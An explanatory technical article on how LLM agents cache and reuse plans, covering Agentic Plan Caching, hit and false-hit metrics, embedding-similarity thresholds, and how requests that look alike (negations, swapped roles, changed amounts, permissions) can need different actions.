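# Wrong reuse of cached plans in LLM agents: when two requests look alike but need different actions

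## How an agent stores and reuses plans

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works out the steps a request needs and then carries them out with tools such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. Its plan is the sequence of steps and tool calls it chooses. Making a plan takes time and money, and people often make similar requests, so some developers have their agents save plans and reuse them. Before making a new plan, such an agent looks for a saved one in a store called a plan cache.

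Two requests can look alike but need different actions. If an agent reuses an old plan for a request it does not fit, it will carry out the wrong steps. The same happens if the plan was right when the agent made it but circumstances have since changed. Often no error message appears, because every step runs correctly even though the plan is outdated or meant for a different request.

### What planning costs

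Many agents work in a loop with two stages. A planner, usually a large and expensive model, produces the next instruction. An actor, which can be a smaller model or ordinary software, carries it out and returns the result. The planner then produces either another instruction or the final answer.

Planning tends to take most of an agent's time. In *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, Li, Wu and Tan (2025) had an agent running on GPT-4 book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing. The agent took about 25 seconds to produce a plan, at a cost of about seven cents, before it looked up any trains. In *Agentic Plan Caching*, Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025) timed the whole loop on 100 questions about company accounts, and planning took 1,813 of the 1,959 seconds. The planner also accounted for about 97% of the cost when every question needed a fresh plan. That share was so high partly because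 the planner's provider charged roughly 14 times as much as the actor's for each token read (a token is a word or part of one) and 56 times as much for each token written.

Much of this planning is repetition. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) asked four models 42 database questions, three times each. For the three models whose reasoning they could measure separately, reasoning made up 95% to 97% of the text generated, although the procedure was the same every time and the answer was a single database query of about 40 tokens. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned on only 4 of its 126 calls and got the most answers right. So a different model would have skipped some of the planning that a plan cache saves.

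In other agents, planning takes up only a small part of the total time. Merchant, Bhure and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines*, profiled an agent that answers questions about industrial equipment. A typical question took 57 seconds, of which the tools took about 35 and planning about 10, so even a perfect plan cache would have cut the wait by less than a fifth. The benefit of a cache also depends on how often requests recur. In the personal-assistant data that Li and colleagues examined, about 30% of requests were identical or similar to an earlier one.

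### Answers, plan templates and recorded procedures

The simplest thing to store is the finished answer. A response cache, often called a semantic cache, returns an old answer when a new request resembles the one that produced it. The software turns each request into an embedding, a vector that represents the text, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they align. If the score reaches a threshold set by the developer, the cache returns the old answer. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives an example where this works well: "Can my dog eat honey" and "what's the deal with dogs and honey" can share an answer.

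Reusing a stored answer often works badly for an agent. If one customer asks about trains to Beijing and the next wants to go from Changsha to Shanghai tomorrow, the old answer lists the wrong trains. Merchant and colleagues point out that even a question repeated word for word can need a different answer, since the status of a work order changes when someone closes it.

The two travel requests do share a procedure. For both, the agent has to work out the date, look up flights and trains, compare prices, check the customer's calendar and recommend an option. Only the date, origin and destination differ. These values are called parameters, and a plan with blanks in place of its parameters is called a plan template. An agent that reuses a template still runs the searches, so it finds current prices.

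A developer can go further and store a recorded procedure, which is a program made from the log of a successful run. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, did this for three everyday tasks, one of which was to move the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and switch off the rest. A second agent read the logs and wrote the workflows. The alarm workflow had 16 steps, 14 of them plain code. In the other two, a model chose from a list of options which alarm the user meant and whether to move it earlier or later. Over 30 fresh instances of the three tasks, the workflows succeeded every time and the original agent succeeded 29 times. The median workflow run was 98 times cheaper and about 76 times faster. However, every instruction in the test had already appeared in the logs, and only the users, dates and data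 were new. The test therefore does not show what the alarm workflow would do with a request that merely resembled the ones it was built from.

Some designs store a plan partly as programs and partly as written steps. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that saves a single completed run this way and has a model take over whenever a program fails. On repeats of the same request, this design cut token use by 74% to 81%, depending on the model.

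These kinds of store differ in how much judgement a model can exercise when reusing an entry. A response cache returns the stored answer without any new judgement. A recorded procedure lets a model make a few choices at points fixed beforehand. With a plan template, a model reads both the template and the new request every time and writes each instruction anew. This takes more computation, but it gives the model a last chance to notice that the plan does not fit. When a script runs in the wrong situation, Weber and Taneja write, there is "no reasoning step in which the mismatch could surface." Researchers have measured wrong reuse mostly in response caches, so applying their error rates to plans requires care.

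### Agentic Plan Caching, step by step

The best-known plan cache for LLM agents, described in *Agentic Plan Caching* (NeurIPS 2025), stores plan templates.

When a request arrives, the software asks a small model (GPT-4o-mini) to reduce it to a keyword for the general goal, without the details of the particular problem. For example, a request to compute the average of all the numbers in a document becomes "mean calculation". This keyword is the cache key, the label or vector that the software computes from a request and uses to look up a stored plan. The software then searches for exactly the same keyword, so "average calculation" would not match. Zhang and colleagues chose exact matching to limit wrong matches and to avoid searching for similar keywords, which gets slow in a large cache.

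If the keyword is there, a small planner (Llama-3.1-8B) takes over. It receives the new request, the task that the template came from, the template's next step and its exchange with the actor so far, then writes the next message to the actor, which in these experiments was also Llama-3.1-8B. In the tests on company accounts, only the actor can see the accounts. They exchange messages until the small planner produces a final answer. The published pseudocode has no step between the keyword match and this exchange to check whether the template suits the request, and no way to return to the large planner once the exchange has begun.

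If the keyword is not in the cache, the large planner (GPT-4o) works through the request from scratch, with the same actor. The software then turns the log of the run into a template: a fixed rule removes the long stretches of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini removes names and numbers, and the result is stored under the keyword. According to the paper's description, this happens when the run has ended with correct outputs, but the pseudocode has no step that checks them, and a working agent seldom has a reference answer to check against. A mistake by the large planner could therefore become the template for every later request with that keyword.

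The paper's example is a question about the retailer Costco's working capital ratio in the 2019 financial year, which the question defines as total current assets divided by total current liabilities. Without a cached plan, GPT-4o breaks the task down at some length and then requests the two figures from the actor. The actor finds current assets of $23,485 million and current liabilities of $23,237 million in the balance sheet. GPT-4o checks whether this is enough information, concludes that it is, and divides to get 1.01.

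The template left in the cache under the keyword "working capital ratio" has two rounds. The first retrieves total current assets and total current liabilities from the statement of financial position, and the second divides assets by liabilities. When someone later asks for Best Buy's 2021 ratio, GPT-4o-mini produces the same keyword, and the small planner fills in the new company and year and requests the two figures. The actor returns $12,540 million and $10,521 million, so the agent gets the answer, 1.19, without using GPT-4o. The template supplies both the breakdown of the task and the point at which to stop, which saves further rounds of questions.

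On average across benchmarks ranging from company accounts to competition mathematics and open-ended research tasks, cost fell by 50.31% and the agent kept 96.61% of the accuracy it reached when the large planner did everything. Latency fell by 27.28% on 100 of the company-accounts questions, 46 of which matched a stored template. Latency fell less than cost partly because making each new template takes about four seconds.

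The average accuracy ratio hides differences between tasks. On the research tasks, accuracy fell from 37.58% to 36.97% while the cost fell by three quarters. On the company accounts, accuracy fell from 91% to 85.5%, which is 11 more wrong answers in 200. The agent may have used a template that did not fit, or the small planner may have misapplied one that did.

With no cache and only the small planner, Llama-3.1-8B, the agent got 54% of the company-accounts questions right. So on a cache hit, much of the small planner's accuracy comes from the template, and a planner that relies so heavily on its template is probably not good at spotting a bad one. However, all three models date from 2024, and so do the prices and the small planner's weakness. A small model from late 2026 might well do better with the same templates.

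The idea of reusing stored plans is much older than language models. In case-based planning, a branch of symbolic AI, a program solves a new problem by retrieving the plan for a similar one and adapting it. People usually wrote these plans by hand in a formal language. Researchers in that field also found that stored knowledge can slow a system down unless it is pruned, which Weber and Taneja consider a current risk for agents.

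### Counting hits, misses and errors

A hit is a request that the agent serves from the cache, and a miss is one that it plans afresh. A false hit is a hit whose stored plan is wrong for the new request. A false miss is a request that the agent plans afresh although a stored plan would have served. Take an invented agent that receives 1,000 requests:

| | A stored plan fits | The stored plan does not fit | Total |
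|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reuses the stored plan (hit) | 380 | 20 (false hits) | 400 |
| Agent plans afresh (miss) | 150 (false misses) | 450 | 600 |

The hit rate, also called coverage, is the share of all requests that the cache serves. The false-hit rate is the share of hits that are false, and the overall error rate is the share of all requests that end in a false hit. If a cache serves 400 of 1,000 requests and 20 of those hits are false, its hit rate is 40%, its false-hit rate is 5%, and its overall error rate is 2%.

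The last two rates are easy to confuse, and published studies use both. Xin and Abouelseoud divide by all requests. If hitᵢ is 1 when the cache serves request *i* and 0 otherwise, and correctᵢ is 1 when the stored item is right for that request, then over *N* requests they compute

H = (1/N) Σ hitᵢ  and  E = (1/N) Σ hitᵢ (1 − correctᵢ).

The false-hit rate is E divided by H, where E is the overall error rate and H is the hit rate. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (Basu, 2026) instead defines a cache's "safety" as the share of hits that are correct. For the invented agent, this would be 95%.

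Studies can report wrong reuse as a share of all requests (the overall error rate) or as a share of requests served from the cache, and the choice matters. Suppose one agent serves 40% of its requests from the cache and gets 5% of those wrong, while another serves 10% from the cache and gets 20% of those wrong. Both have an overall error rate of 2%, but a request that receives a stored plan is four times as likely to go wrong with the second agent. A cautious cache can have a very low overall error rate just because it is rarely used. Neither rate includes errors after fresh planning, so an agent that never reuses a plan wrongly can still make many mistakes.

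### Why a false hit is worse than a false miss

After a false miss, the agent makes a new plan, as it would without a cache. This takes another half a minute and costs a few cents, but the result is as good as the planner can make it. After a false hit, the agent acts on a plan made for a different request. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast between extra waiting and an incorrect plan.

Reusing the wrong stored plan can do more damage than reusing the wrong stored answer. Xin and Abouelseoud note that "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar but need different answers. A customer who gets the wrong answer from a response cache has a chance to read it and stop. An agent that looks up a plan for pausing a subscription and finds the one for cancelling may cancel the subscription.

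As a rough model, suppose each hit saves an amount *s* in planning, a false hit does damage *d*, and *p* is the false-hit rate. Reuse then saves money on average only if *p* is below *s*/*d*. The ticket plan cost seven cents, so if undoing a wrong booking costs 70 dollars, reuse loses money once more than one hit in a thousand is false. Counting the value of the user's time would loosen this limit a little. For a task that only looks something up, *d* may be close to zero, and a false-hit rate of a few percent may be tolerable. An agent that does both kinds of work therefore has no single acceptable rate.

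One response is to store no plan for dangerous cases. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system that turns logs into mostly fixed procedures. The system rejected a recurring task that spanned a music service and a to-do list. The task included an irreversible action, and the logs did not show exactly what that action should be.

### Where errors enter

The difference between two requests can first be lost in the key. Suppose a later question about Best Buy defined the working capital ratio without inventories. GPT-4o-mini could easily produce the same keyword as before, since it is instructed to drop particulars, and the lookup would then contain no information about the difference.

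The agent then decides whether to accept a stored plan. Agentic Plan Caching only checks whether two keywords are identical. Other systems accept any plan whose similarity or confidence score is above a threshold, and a few use a verifier (a second model or a rule) to judge whether the plan fits the new request. All of these methods can accept a wrong plan or reject a right one.

Even when the cached plan is the right kind, the small planner can adapt it incorrectly. It might request Best Buy's figures for 2019 because that year appeared in the stored task, or overlook a condition that the template has no slot for.

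Errors can also occur during execution. The actor may read the wrong line of the balance sheet, or a tool may return something that the plan did not allow for. Visible failures are easier to recover from. Ni and colleagues turned written instructions into programs before the agent had ever run the task, then examined the results of 84 tasks. On 32 of them, a program failed openly and the model recovered by going back to the instructions. On another 10, a program returned a wrong answer without an error, and 9 of those runs scored zero.

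Finally, a stored plan can become stale, meaning that it was right when the agent made it but no longer fits the current state of the world, the tools or the permissions. For example, a supplier may rename a tool, a manager may withdraw an access right, or a company may rearrange its accounts. The plan is then wrong even if the new request matches the old one word for word.

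## Differences between requests that make a stored plan wrong

Most differences between two requests are harmless to a plan cache. A difference makes the stored plan wrong when it changes which steps the agent has to take, rather than just a value that fills a slot in the plan.

In Basu's example of a harmless difference, "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" need the same tools in the same order, with a different sender. Li and colleagues' ticket-booking agent depends on pairs like this, and removes the date and cities from a request before comparing it with earlier ones.

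Some errors occur even when only the values differ. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) reports a test of GenCache, a cache for prompts that share a structure, on 10,000 synthetic prompts. When only the values varied, GenCache had a hit rate above 97%, with about 2% wrong hits. Most of the wrong hits came from long or complicated product descriptions, which led to poor search results in an online shop. When the verbs varied too, the hit rate fell to 84% and wrong hits became more common. Every hit from GPTCache, a response cache, was wrong, as expected, since a finished answer has no slots for new values.

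### Similar words, different steps

A stored plan is most clearly wrong when the new request asks for a different action on the same object. In Basu's example, "check email" and "send email" have a cosine similarity of 0.91, but the first requires the agent to search the inbox and show what it finds, while the second requires it to write and send a message. If the agent reuses the checking plan when the user wants to write to Alice, it shows the user old messages, and the user probably notices. In the opposite case, the agent sends Alice an email the user didn't ask for.

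Basu also tried a cache key that replaces names with placeholders and keeps the rest of the wording. It produced hits on 69.3% of requests, but only 48.1% of those hits led to the right tools. Basu attributes the errors to requests like "Check email from Alice" and "Send email to Alice", which produce similar templates.

Two requests can also need different actions without a change of verb. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (Bindschaedler, 2026) points out that "total sales last quarter" and "average sales last quarter" look very similar, yet their results differ by a factor of two to ten. (OLAP, online analytical processing, means summarising large tables of business data.) The agent has to add up the sales for the first and average them for the second.

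An added condition is easier to overlook. In siddhu1716's forum thread *Do your tool-using agents re-plan the same task every single time?*, one developer compares "export active users" with "export users active in the last 30 days". For the first, the agent might fetch the users, keep the accounts with the status "active" and write a file. For the second, it has to check whether each user's last activity, which may be recorded in a different table, falls within the past 30 days. An agent that reuses the first plan exports every account marked "active", including those of people who have not logged in for a year. The developer calls the result a "plausible, silently wrong CSV", a data file that opens normally but includes the wrong people.

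This pair also shows that whether reuse is safe depends on the template as well as the requests. If the template has a slot for the whole filter and the agent can access activity dates, the 30-day limit is just another value. If the template only has the instruction "keep the active users", it has no place for the limit, and an agent that fills in slots will drop it.

Leaving a condition out can change the steps as well. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (Rathore, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at PayPal that answers questions from both a database and a collection of slide decks. A user who asks "What is AOV?" (average order value) without giving a period or region probably wants a definition, so the right plan is to search the slides, even though AOV is also a measure in the database. If the user adds a month, the right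 plan is a database query.

Sometimes a value that looks like an ordinary parameter changes the tools or data the agent needs. Merchant and colleagues, in their study of industrial equipment, give the example of asking which failures the efficiency sensor can detect on Chiller 6 and then on Chiller 9. A plan template made for Chiller 6 might work for Chiller 9 if both machines have the same sensors and the same tools can read them. But if Chiller 9's records are in another system, which the request doesn't show, the agent needs different steps. If it reuses the old ones, it may find nothing or return data from the wrong machine.

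Software can look for such changes by extracting names and comparing them. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) lists 20 pairs of questions about different entities. Similarity alone approved all 20, because only pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.40 were listed. A filter comparing the entities blocked only 15 of them. This was a response cache, where any change of entity can make the answer wrong. In a plan cache, the same filter would also block many harmless changes, such as Alice to Bob, unless the software first removed the values that fill the plan's slots.

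A request can also contain several tasks. For "Check my email and then send a reply", the agent has to read the messages, work out which one to answer, write the reply and send it. If it matches the request to a stored plan for checking email, it checks the email and stops, and the user may believe that the reply was sent. GenCache had a related problem when users split one instruction over several sentences. Basu tested two models on recognising requests with more than one task. The smaller model got 17 of 18 right and the other, more than ten times as large, got none, but 18 messages are too few to show which kind of model is better at this.

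### Negation, numbers and roles

Some requests share nearly all their words but mean opposite things. An agent told to "withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" should find those participants and stop their doses. If it reused a plan stored for "administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness", it would find the same people and order the drug for them.

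This example comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts still mean the same thing. One program was supposed to detect when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original, and raised an alarm if their similarity was below 0.60. In Frias's test, it approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and all 15 that kept it. The lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, and the drug pair scored 0.9608.

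A stricter threshold would not have fixed this. Frias measured how well the similarity score ranked faithful rewrites above altered ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For negation, the results on two sets of texts were 0.43 and 0.44, slightly worse than chance. For changed quantities they were 0.16 and 0.07, which means an instruction with a changed quantity usually scored closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. For "must" weakened to "should", they were 0 and 0.125.

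People can reverse an instruction by changing one word, but they usually change many words when they rephrase it. In another set of pairs that Frias built, reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (the words the two texts share, divided by all the words in either), and full rephrasings had about 0.06. A similarity score that mostly follows wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the rephrasing.

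When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups separated them fairly well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.90. This suggests that embeddings carry some information about negation, but differences in wording obscure it. This helps a cache little, because users do not match their wording to earlier requests. Putting one of the two best models into the failed program still gave results no better than chance. The sets were small, though, with ten pairs of each type, and a single model generated the texts.

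Negation is also hard for embeddings in larger tests, but newer models do better. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports results on a benchmark with negations, antonyms and combinations of the two, where random guessing scores 33.33%. An older group of models averaged 33.32%, while newer general-purpose models averaged 58.64%. Among the newer models, the larger ones did better than the smaller ones.

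Swapped roles cause a similar problem. "Forward Ana's email to Ben" and "Forward Ben's email to Ana" need the same steps, so one template works for both if the agent puts each name in the right slot. If the agent mixes up the names, it sends a private message to the wrong person.

Two requests can also need different plans because the same word plays a different role in each. In "Send the weather report to John", the weather report is a document, so the agent has to find it, look up John's address and send it. A cache that matches on topic could treat this as a question about the weather, and the agent would then fetch a forecast and show it to the user instead of sending John the report.

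*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) measured how often changes like these mislead 29 embedding models. The test began with pairs of sentences that mean the same, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and "The snake bites the tiger". Software then made one change, producing, for example, "The tiger bites the snake". A model failed if it placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase. Swapped roles misled the models 20.84% of the time, negation 29.17% and antonyms 30.96%. A cache could do worse, because it accepts any match above its threshold, even if a paraphrase would have scored higher.

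Numbers are even harder for embedding models. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. The models should have placed this question closer to the 20% answer. Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, they chose the correct answer 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. The best single result was 74.2%, for numbers such as 0.8, and the average for four-digit numbers was exactly 50%.

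This task requires more of an embedding than a cache does, because the model has to represent that 20 is more than 15, whereas a cache only needs to distinguish 20 from 5. Frias's results for changed quantities, which are closer to what a cache needs, are no better.

A cached plan usually has slots for numbers, which the agent fills in for each request, so a cache can often match requests safely without comparing their numbers. This fails when a different number requires different steps. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 and requires a manager's approval above that. A plan stored for a $20 refund has no approval step. If the agent reuses it for a $2,000 refund, it fills in the right amount and pays it without approval.

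Rathore and colleagues tested several of these differences together, using 200 queries they wrote for PayPal's response cache. Of these, 54 paraphrased earlier queries and 146 needed a different answer. The 146 included 62 with a different measure, region or period, 36 with a different kind of analysis and 30 reversals such as "growth" and "decline". All 146 passed the embedding filter, while 7 of the 54 paraphrases failed it. A higher threshold might have stopped some of the wrong matches, but it would also have risked rejecting more paraphrases. The team designed the queries to mislead such a filter, so ordinary traffic would contain far fewer misleading queries.

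### One wording, several right plans

In all the cases so far, the two requests differ in their text. But the same words can also call for different plans.

A manager who asks for "revenue by region" may mean gross revenue, before deductions such as refunds, or net revenue, after them. Both readings lead to valid database queries, but the queries use different columns. If the agent first stored a plan for gross revenue and the next person means net, reusing the plan gives that person a correct gross total instead of the net total they wanted.

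Bindschaedler measured how often a model misreads questions like this. In his cache, a language model turns each question into a structured record of the measure, grouping, filters and dates, and the cache reuses a result only if two records match exactly. He wrote 63 questions meant to be ambiguous and gave them to GPT-4o-mini. In the results below, a "wrong" record fits the database but does not match what the question meant, and an "invalid" record is one the software could reject automatically.

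| Source of ambiguity | Questions | Right | Wrong | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a measure ("revenue") | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Time ("last month" with no current date) | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Category ("area" as a zone or a borough) | 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Calculation ("average trips" as a mean or a count) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Several measures in one question | 15 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 28 | 30 | 5 |

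The model got 44.4% of the questions exactly right. Of its 35 errors, 30 were well formed, so checking the record against the database could not catch them. Claude 3.5 Haiku got 60.3% right, but all 25 of its errors were well formed. Both models are from 2024, and current ones may well handle such questions better. But even a better model cannot work out "last month" without the current date, or determine which kind of revenue a company means if the company has not defined it.

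Bindschaedler then added rules that reject common kinds of ambiguity, such as a relative date with no fixed reference or a vague word for a place. The rules cut the number of wrong records from 30 to 9, but the cache then rejected 54% of the questions. Judging from these figures, the rules also rejected 8 of the 28 correct records. Of the 29 records that remained, 9 were still wrong.

Because the questions were written to be difficult, 44.4% is a poor guide to everyday use. GPT-4o-mini got 51.3% right on 150 questions that other people had written for a public benchmark, so the problem is not limited to trick questions.

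An agent without a cache can make these errors of interpretation too, but a stored misreading also reaches later users. To limit this, Bindschaedler suggests letting questions in ordinary language use stored results but not add new ones, so that only queries already written in database code can fill the cache.

Relative dates did worst in the test, with 10 of 12 wrong, and they can cause errors even when the model interprets them correctly. Suppose someone asks for "yesterday's failed payments" on Monday and again on Tuesday. Both times, the agent needs to work out the date, search that day's payments and list the failures. A template that stores the first step works on any day, but if it stores Sunday's date instead, Tuesday's request returns a normal-looking list of Sunday's failures.

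The right plan can depend on who is asking as much as on when they ask. If a payroll manager types "Show me the salaries in my department", the agent should query the payroll records, but if a new employee types the same words, it should refuse or ask for authorisation. Reusing the manager's plan for the employee does little harm if the payroll tool checks the employee's own access rights, because the query then visibly fails. If the agent instead uses its own account, which has broad access, it may reveal everyone's pay.

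The right action can also depend on the earlier conversation. "What about Germany?" calls for a database query after a question about sales in France, but for a search of the slides after a question about a strategy document. PayPal's system restores the conversation before it checks the cache, so that the follow-up inherits the earlier measure and period. *Beyond Query Similarity* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) assembles 3,225 pairs of requests to test a response cache, and includes changes in the conversation, the user's authorisation and the state of the tools. Requests with identical words have identical embeddings, so no similarity threshold can separate them. The agent has to get the missing facts from elsewhere. Bindschaedler's record, for instance, has an optional owner field, so that entries for different users or organisations stay separate.

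### What the text shows

| Difference | Example | Possible result of reuse | Visible in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different action | Check email / send email | Agent sends an unwanted message | Yes |
| Added condition | Active users / users active in the last 30 days | File contains the wrong people | Yes |
| Parameter that changes the tools or data | Chiller 6 / Chiller 9 | Agent searches the wrong system | The new value is; its effect on the steps depends on the equipment |
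| Number that crosses a limit | Refund $20 / refund $2,000 | Agent pays without approval | The amount is; the limit depends on company rules |
| Several tasks | Check email / check email and send a reply | Agent does half the work | Yes |
| Negation or reversal | Withhold the drug / administer the drug | Agent does the opposite | Yes |
| Swapped roles | Show the weather report / send the weather report to John | Agent shows a forecast and sends nothing | Yes |
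| Ambiguous term | Revenue as gross / revenue as net | Correct total of the wrong thing | No; depends on the company's definitions or the user's meaning |
| Relative date | "Yesterday" on Monday / on Tuesday | Results for the wrong day | No; depends on when the user asks |
| Different user or permission | Salary request from a manager / from a new employee | Agent reveals private data | No; depends on identity and access rights |
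| Different conversation | "What about Germany?" after sales / after strategy | Agent searches the wrong source | No; depends on earlier messages |

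## Matching requests by embedding similarity

Many caches find a stored plan or answer by comparing embeddings. The software embeds each new request, searches for the nearest stored vector and reuses that entry if the cosine similarity reaches a set threshold. After a miss, it usually stores the new plan.

For two vectors **u** and **v**, the cosine similarity is

cos(**u**, **v**) = (**u** · **v**) / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖).

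The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, so only direction affects the score. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96.

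Few of the errors come from failing to find the nearest vector. Most occur because two requests can have a high similarity score but need different actions. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026) searched 499,000 stored vectors with an approximate index. It found the true nearest vector 98.9% of the time and typically took half a millisecond, compared with 17 milliseconds for an exact search.

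### Why one threshold fails

In Basu's measurements, "check email" and "send email" have a similarity score of 0.91, although they need different tools. "Check NVDA price" and "What's NVDA trading at?" both ask for Nvidia's share price, but they score only about 0.65. Any threshold low enough to match the two share-price requests therefore also matches the two email requests. With a threshold of 0.80, the agent would reuse the wrong plan for email and plan the share-price request afresh when it could have reused the cached plan.

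A developer could get around this example by giving each stored plan its own threshold, which a later section covers, since the two pairs involve different plans. But the same conflict can arise within a single plan. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, state the general condition. Take a stored request *k*, a new request *q*⁺ that its stored item fits, and another, *q*⁻, that it does not fit. If

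cos(E(*k*), E(*q*⁻)) ≥ cos(E(*k*), E(*q*⁺)),

where E turns a text into its embedding, then every threshold that admits *q*⁺ also admits *q*⁻. Suppose the cache holds a plan for "check email". A user who types "anything new in my inbox?" can safely get that plan only if the question scores above 0.91. Otherwise any threshold low enough to let it in also lets in "send email".

Raising the similarity threshold made hits only slightly more accurate when Basu tested it on 1,193 English requests to personal agents, using a simplified version of GPTCache. Going from 0.70 to 0.85 cut the hit rate from 16.9% to 5.6%, but the share of hits that were correct only rose from 83.1% to 84.8%. Errors fell from about 2.9% of all requests to 0.9%, almost entirely because the cache served fewer requests. Basu counted a hit as correct if it fell in the right one of 20 broad classes, and never ran the plans.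 One of those classes covers finding a recipe, getting directions and recommending a film, so the share of plans that would have worked may be lower.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, found much the same with a response cache. For *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache*, its engineers ran 63,796 chatbot questions and paraphrases through the cache. At a similarity threshold of 0.75, the cache answered 90.3% of questions, and 91.2% of those answers were correct. At 0.99, it answered 23.5%, and 92.1% of those answers were correct. So about 8% of hits were still wrong when the cache accepted only near-identical questions. AWS does not explain how it judged the answers, and some errors may come from bad stored answers rather than bad matches. Short queries seem harder. Xin and Abouelseoud's figures for a set of web searches imply that about one hit in eight was wrong even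 at 0.99.

Frias's comparison of reversals and rephrasings helps explain these results. Reversals tend to keep more of the original wording, so raising the threshold rejects rephrasings at least as fast as it rejects reversals. Merchant and colleagues similarly note that, for equipment queries, tuning the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Very low thresholds are still worse. When AWS lowered the threshold to 0.50, the share of correct answers fell to 87.5%, and the cache served only 4 percentage points more questions than at 0.75.

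By contrast, *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.80 separated duplicate questions from non-duplicates with "minimal overlap". But that test used ready-made pairs of questions, while a working cache picks the highest-scoring entry from everything it has stored. The more it stores, the more likely it is to hold an entry that is similar to the request but wrong for it.

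Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested nine embedding models on 74,265 pairs, first by having them judge ready-made pairs and then by having them choose a match from all the stored sentences. On the ready-made pairs, the best model scored 0.833 out of a possible 1. The second score was the share of hits that were correct, averaged over every possible hit rate. A perfect model would score about 0.81 on it, because 55% of the requests had no right match to find. The same model scored 0.445, and the six general-purpose models scored between 0.35 and 0.38. This scoring was strict, because a hit counted as correct only if the model picked the one sentence paired with the request, though another stored sentence might have served equally well. Even so, a good result on pairs is weak evidence that a cache will work.

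A threshold is also meaningful only for a specific embedding model. Kulkarni and colleagues found that unrelated questions have an average similarity of about 0 in one popular model, MiniLM, and between 0.69 and 0.76 in another, gte-base. When they used their MiniLM threshold of 0.55 with gte-base, every request became a hit. A developer who switches models without changing the threshold could see the hit rate jump to 100% and mistake it for an improvement. Basu's 0.91 and 0.65 would also differ in another model, although the conflict between them might well remain.

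### From GPTCache to current guidance

GPTCache (Fu and Feng, 2023) is an early open-source response cache that later studies often use as a baseline. Its developers settled on a threshold of 0.7. In one test, 1,000 rephrasings of cached queries produced 876 hits, of which 39 (4.5%) were wrong. In another test, half of the 1,160 queries were unrelated to anything in the cache, and 21 of 570 hits were wrong. The first test used only rephrasings, and the unrelated queries in the second are easy to reject, so neither test shows much about how the cache handles pairs like "check email" and "send email".

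Fu and Feng warn that a cache can return a wrong answer because most embedding models are probably built for search, where a text that says the opposite of the query can still be a useful result. When they stored sentences with related or opposite meanings, none caused a false hit, but they suspected that one of their models had already been trained on that data.

If every request contains the same long instructions, the embeddings mostly represent those instructions, and nearly all requests match. Kulkarni and colleagues found this problem with chatbot prompts. They used a small language model to judge whether the answer to a stored prompt would also serve the new one. Among the closest tenth of matches, it judged the stored answer suitable for only 8.9%, and many of the rejected pairs shared a template and differed in the text inserted into it. No person checked these judgements. An agent's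 standing instructions could have the same effect if the developer embeds them along with the request.

Current guidance from cloud providers is more cautious than GPTCache's 0.7. In its Azure API Management documentation, Microsoft recommends removing system messages (the standing instructions) before the comparison. On Microsoft's scale, unlike GPTCache's, lower numbers are stricter. Microsoft suggests starting at 0.05 and warns that anything above 0.2 may lead to mismatches and that the cache can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe".

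For ordinary response caches, AWS's *Best practices* suggests starting with a similarity threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 and lowering it gradually while monitoring accuracy. At 0.95, it rates the risk to quality as "very low" and lists medical, legal and financial applications as suitable. This is hard to reconcile with AWS's own test, in which 7.4% of cache hits at 0.95 were wrong. The sample code published with that test uses a default threshold of 0.8.

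AWS's separate guidance for agents, *AGENTCOST02-BP03 Use intelligent caching to reduce redundant model invocations*, contains the often-repeated example of a similarity above 0.95, which applies to stored answers. For plan templates, AWS recommends looking them up by task type and the kinds of parameters the task takes, with no similarity score, so the 0.95 example doesn't apply to plan caches.

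### How AgentReuse matches plans

AgentReuse uses a similarity threshold for plans, but it first changes the text it compares. Li and colleagues published it in Chinese in 2024 and in English in December 2025. The ticket-booking example comes from this system, which is designed for personal assistants on phones and in homes.

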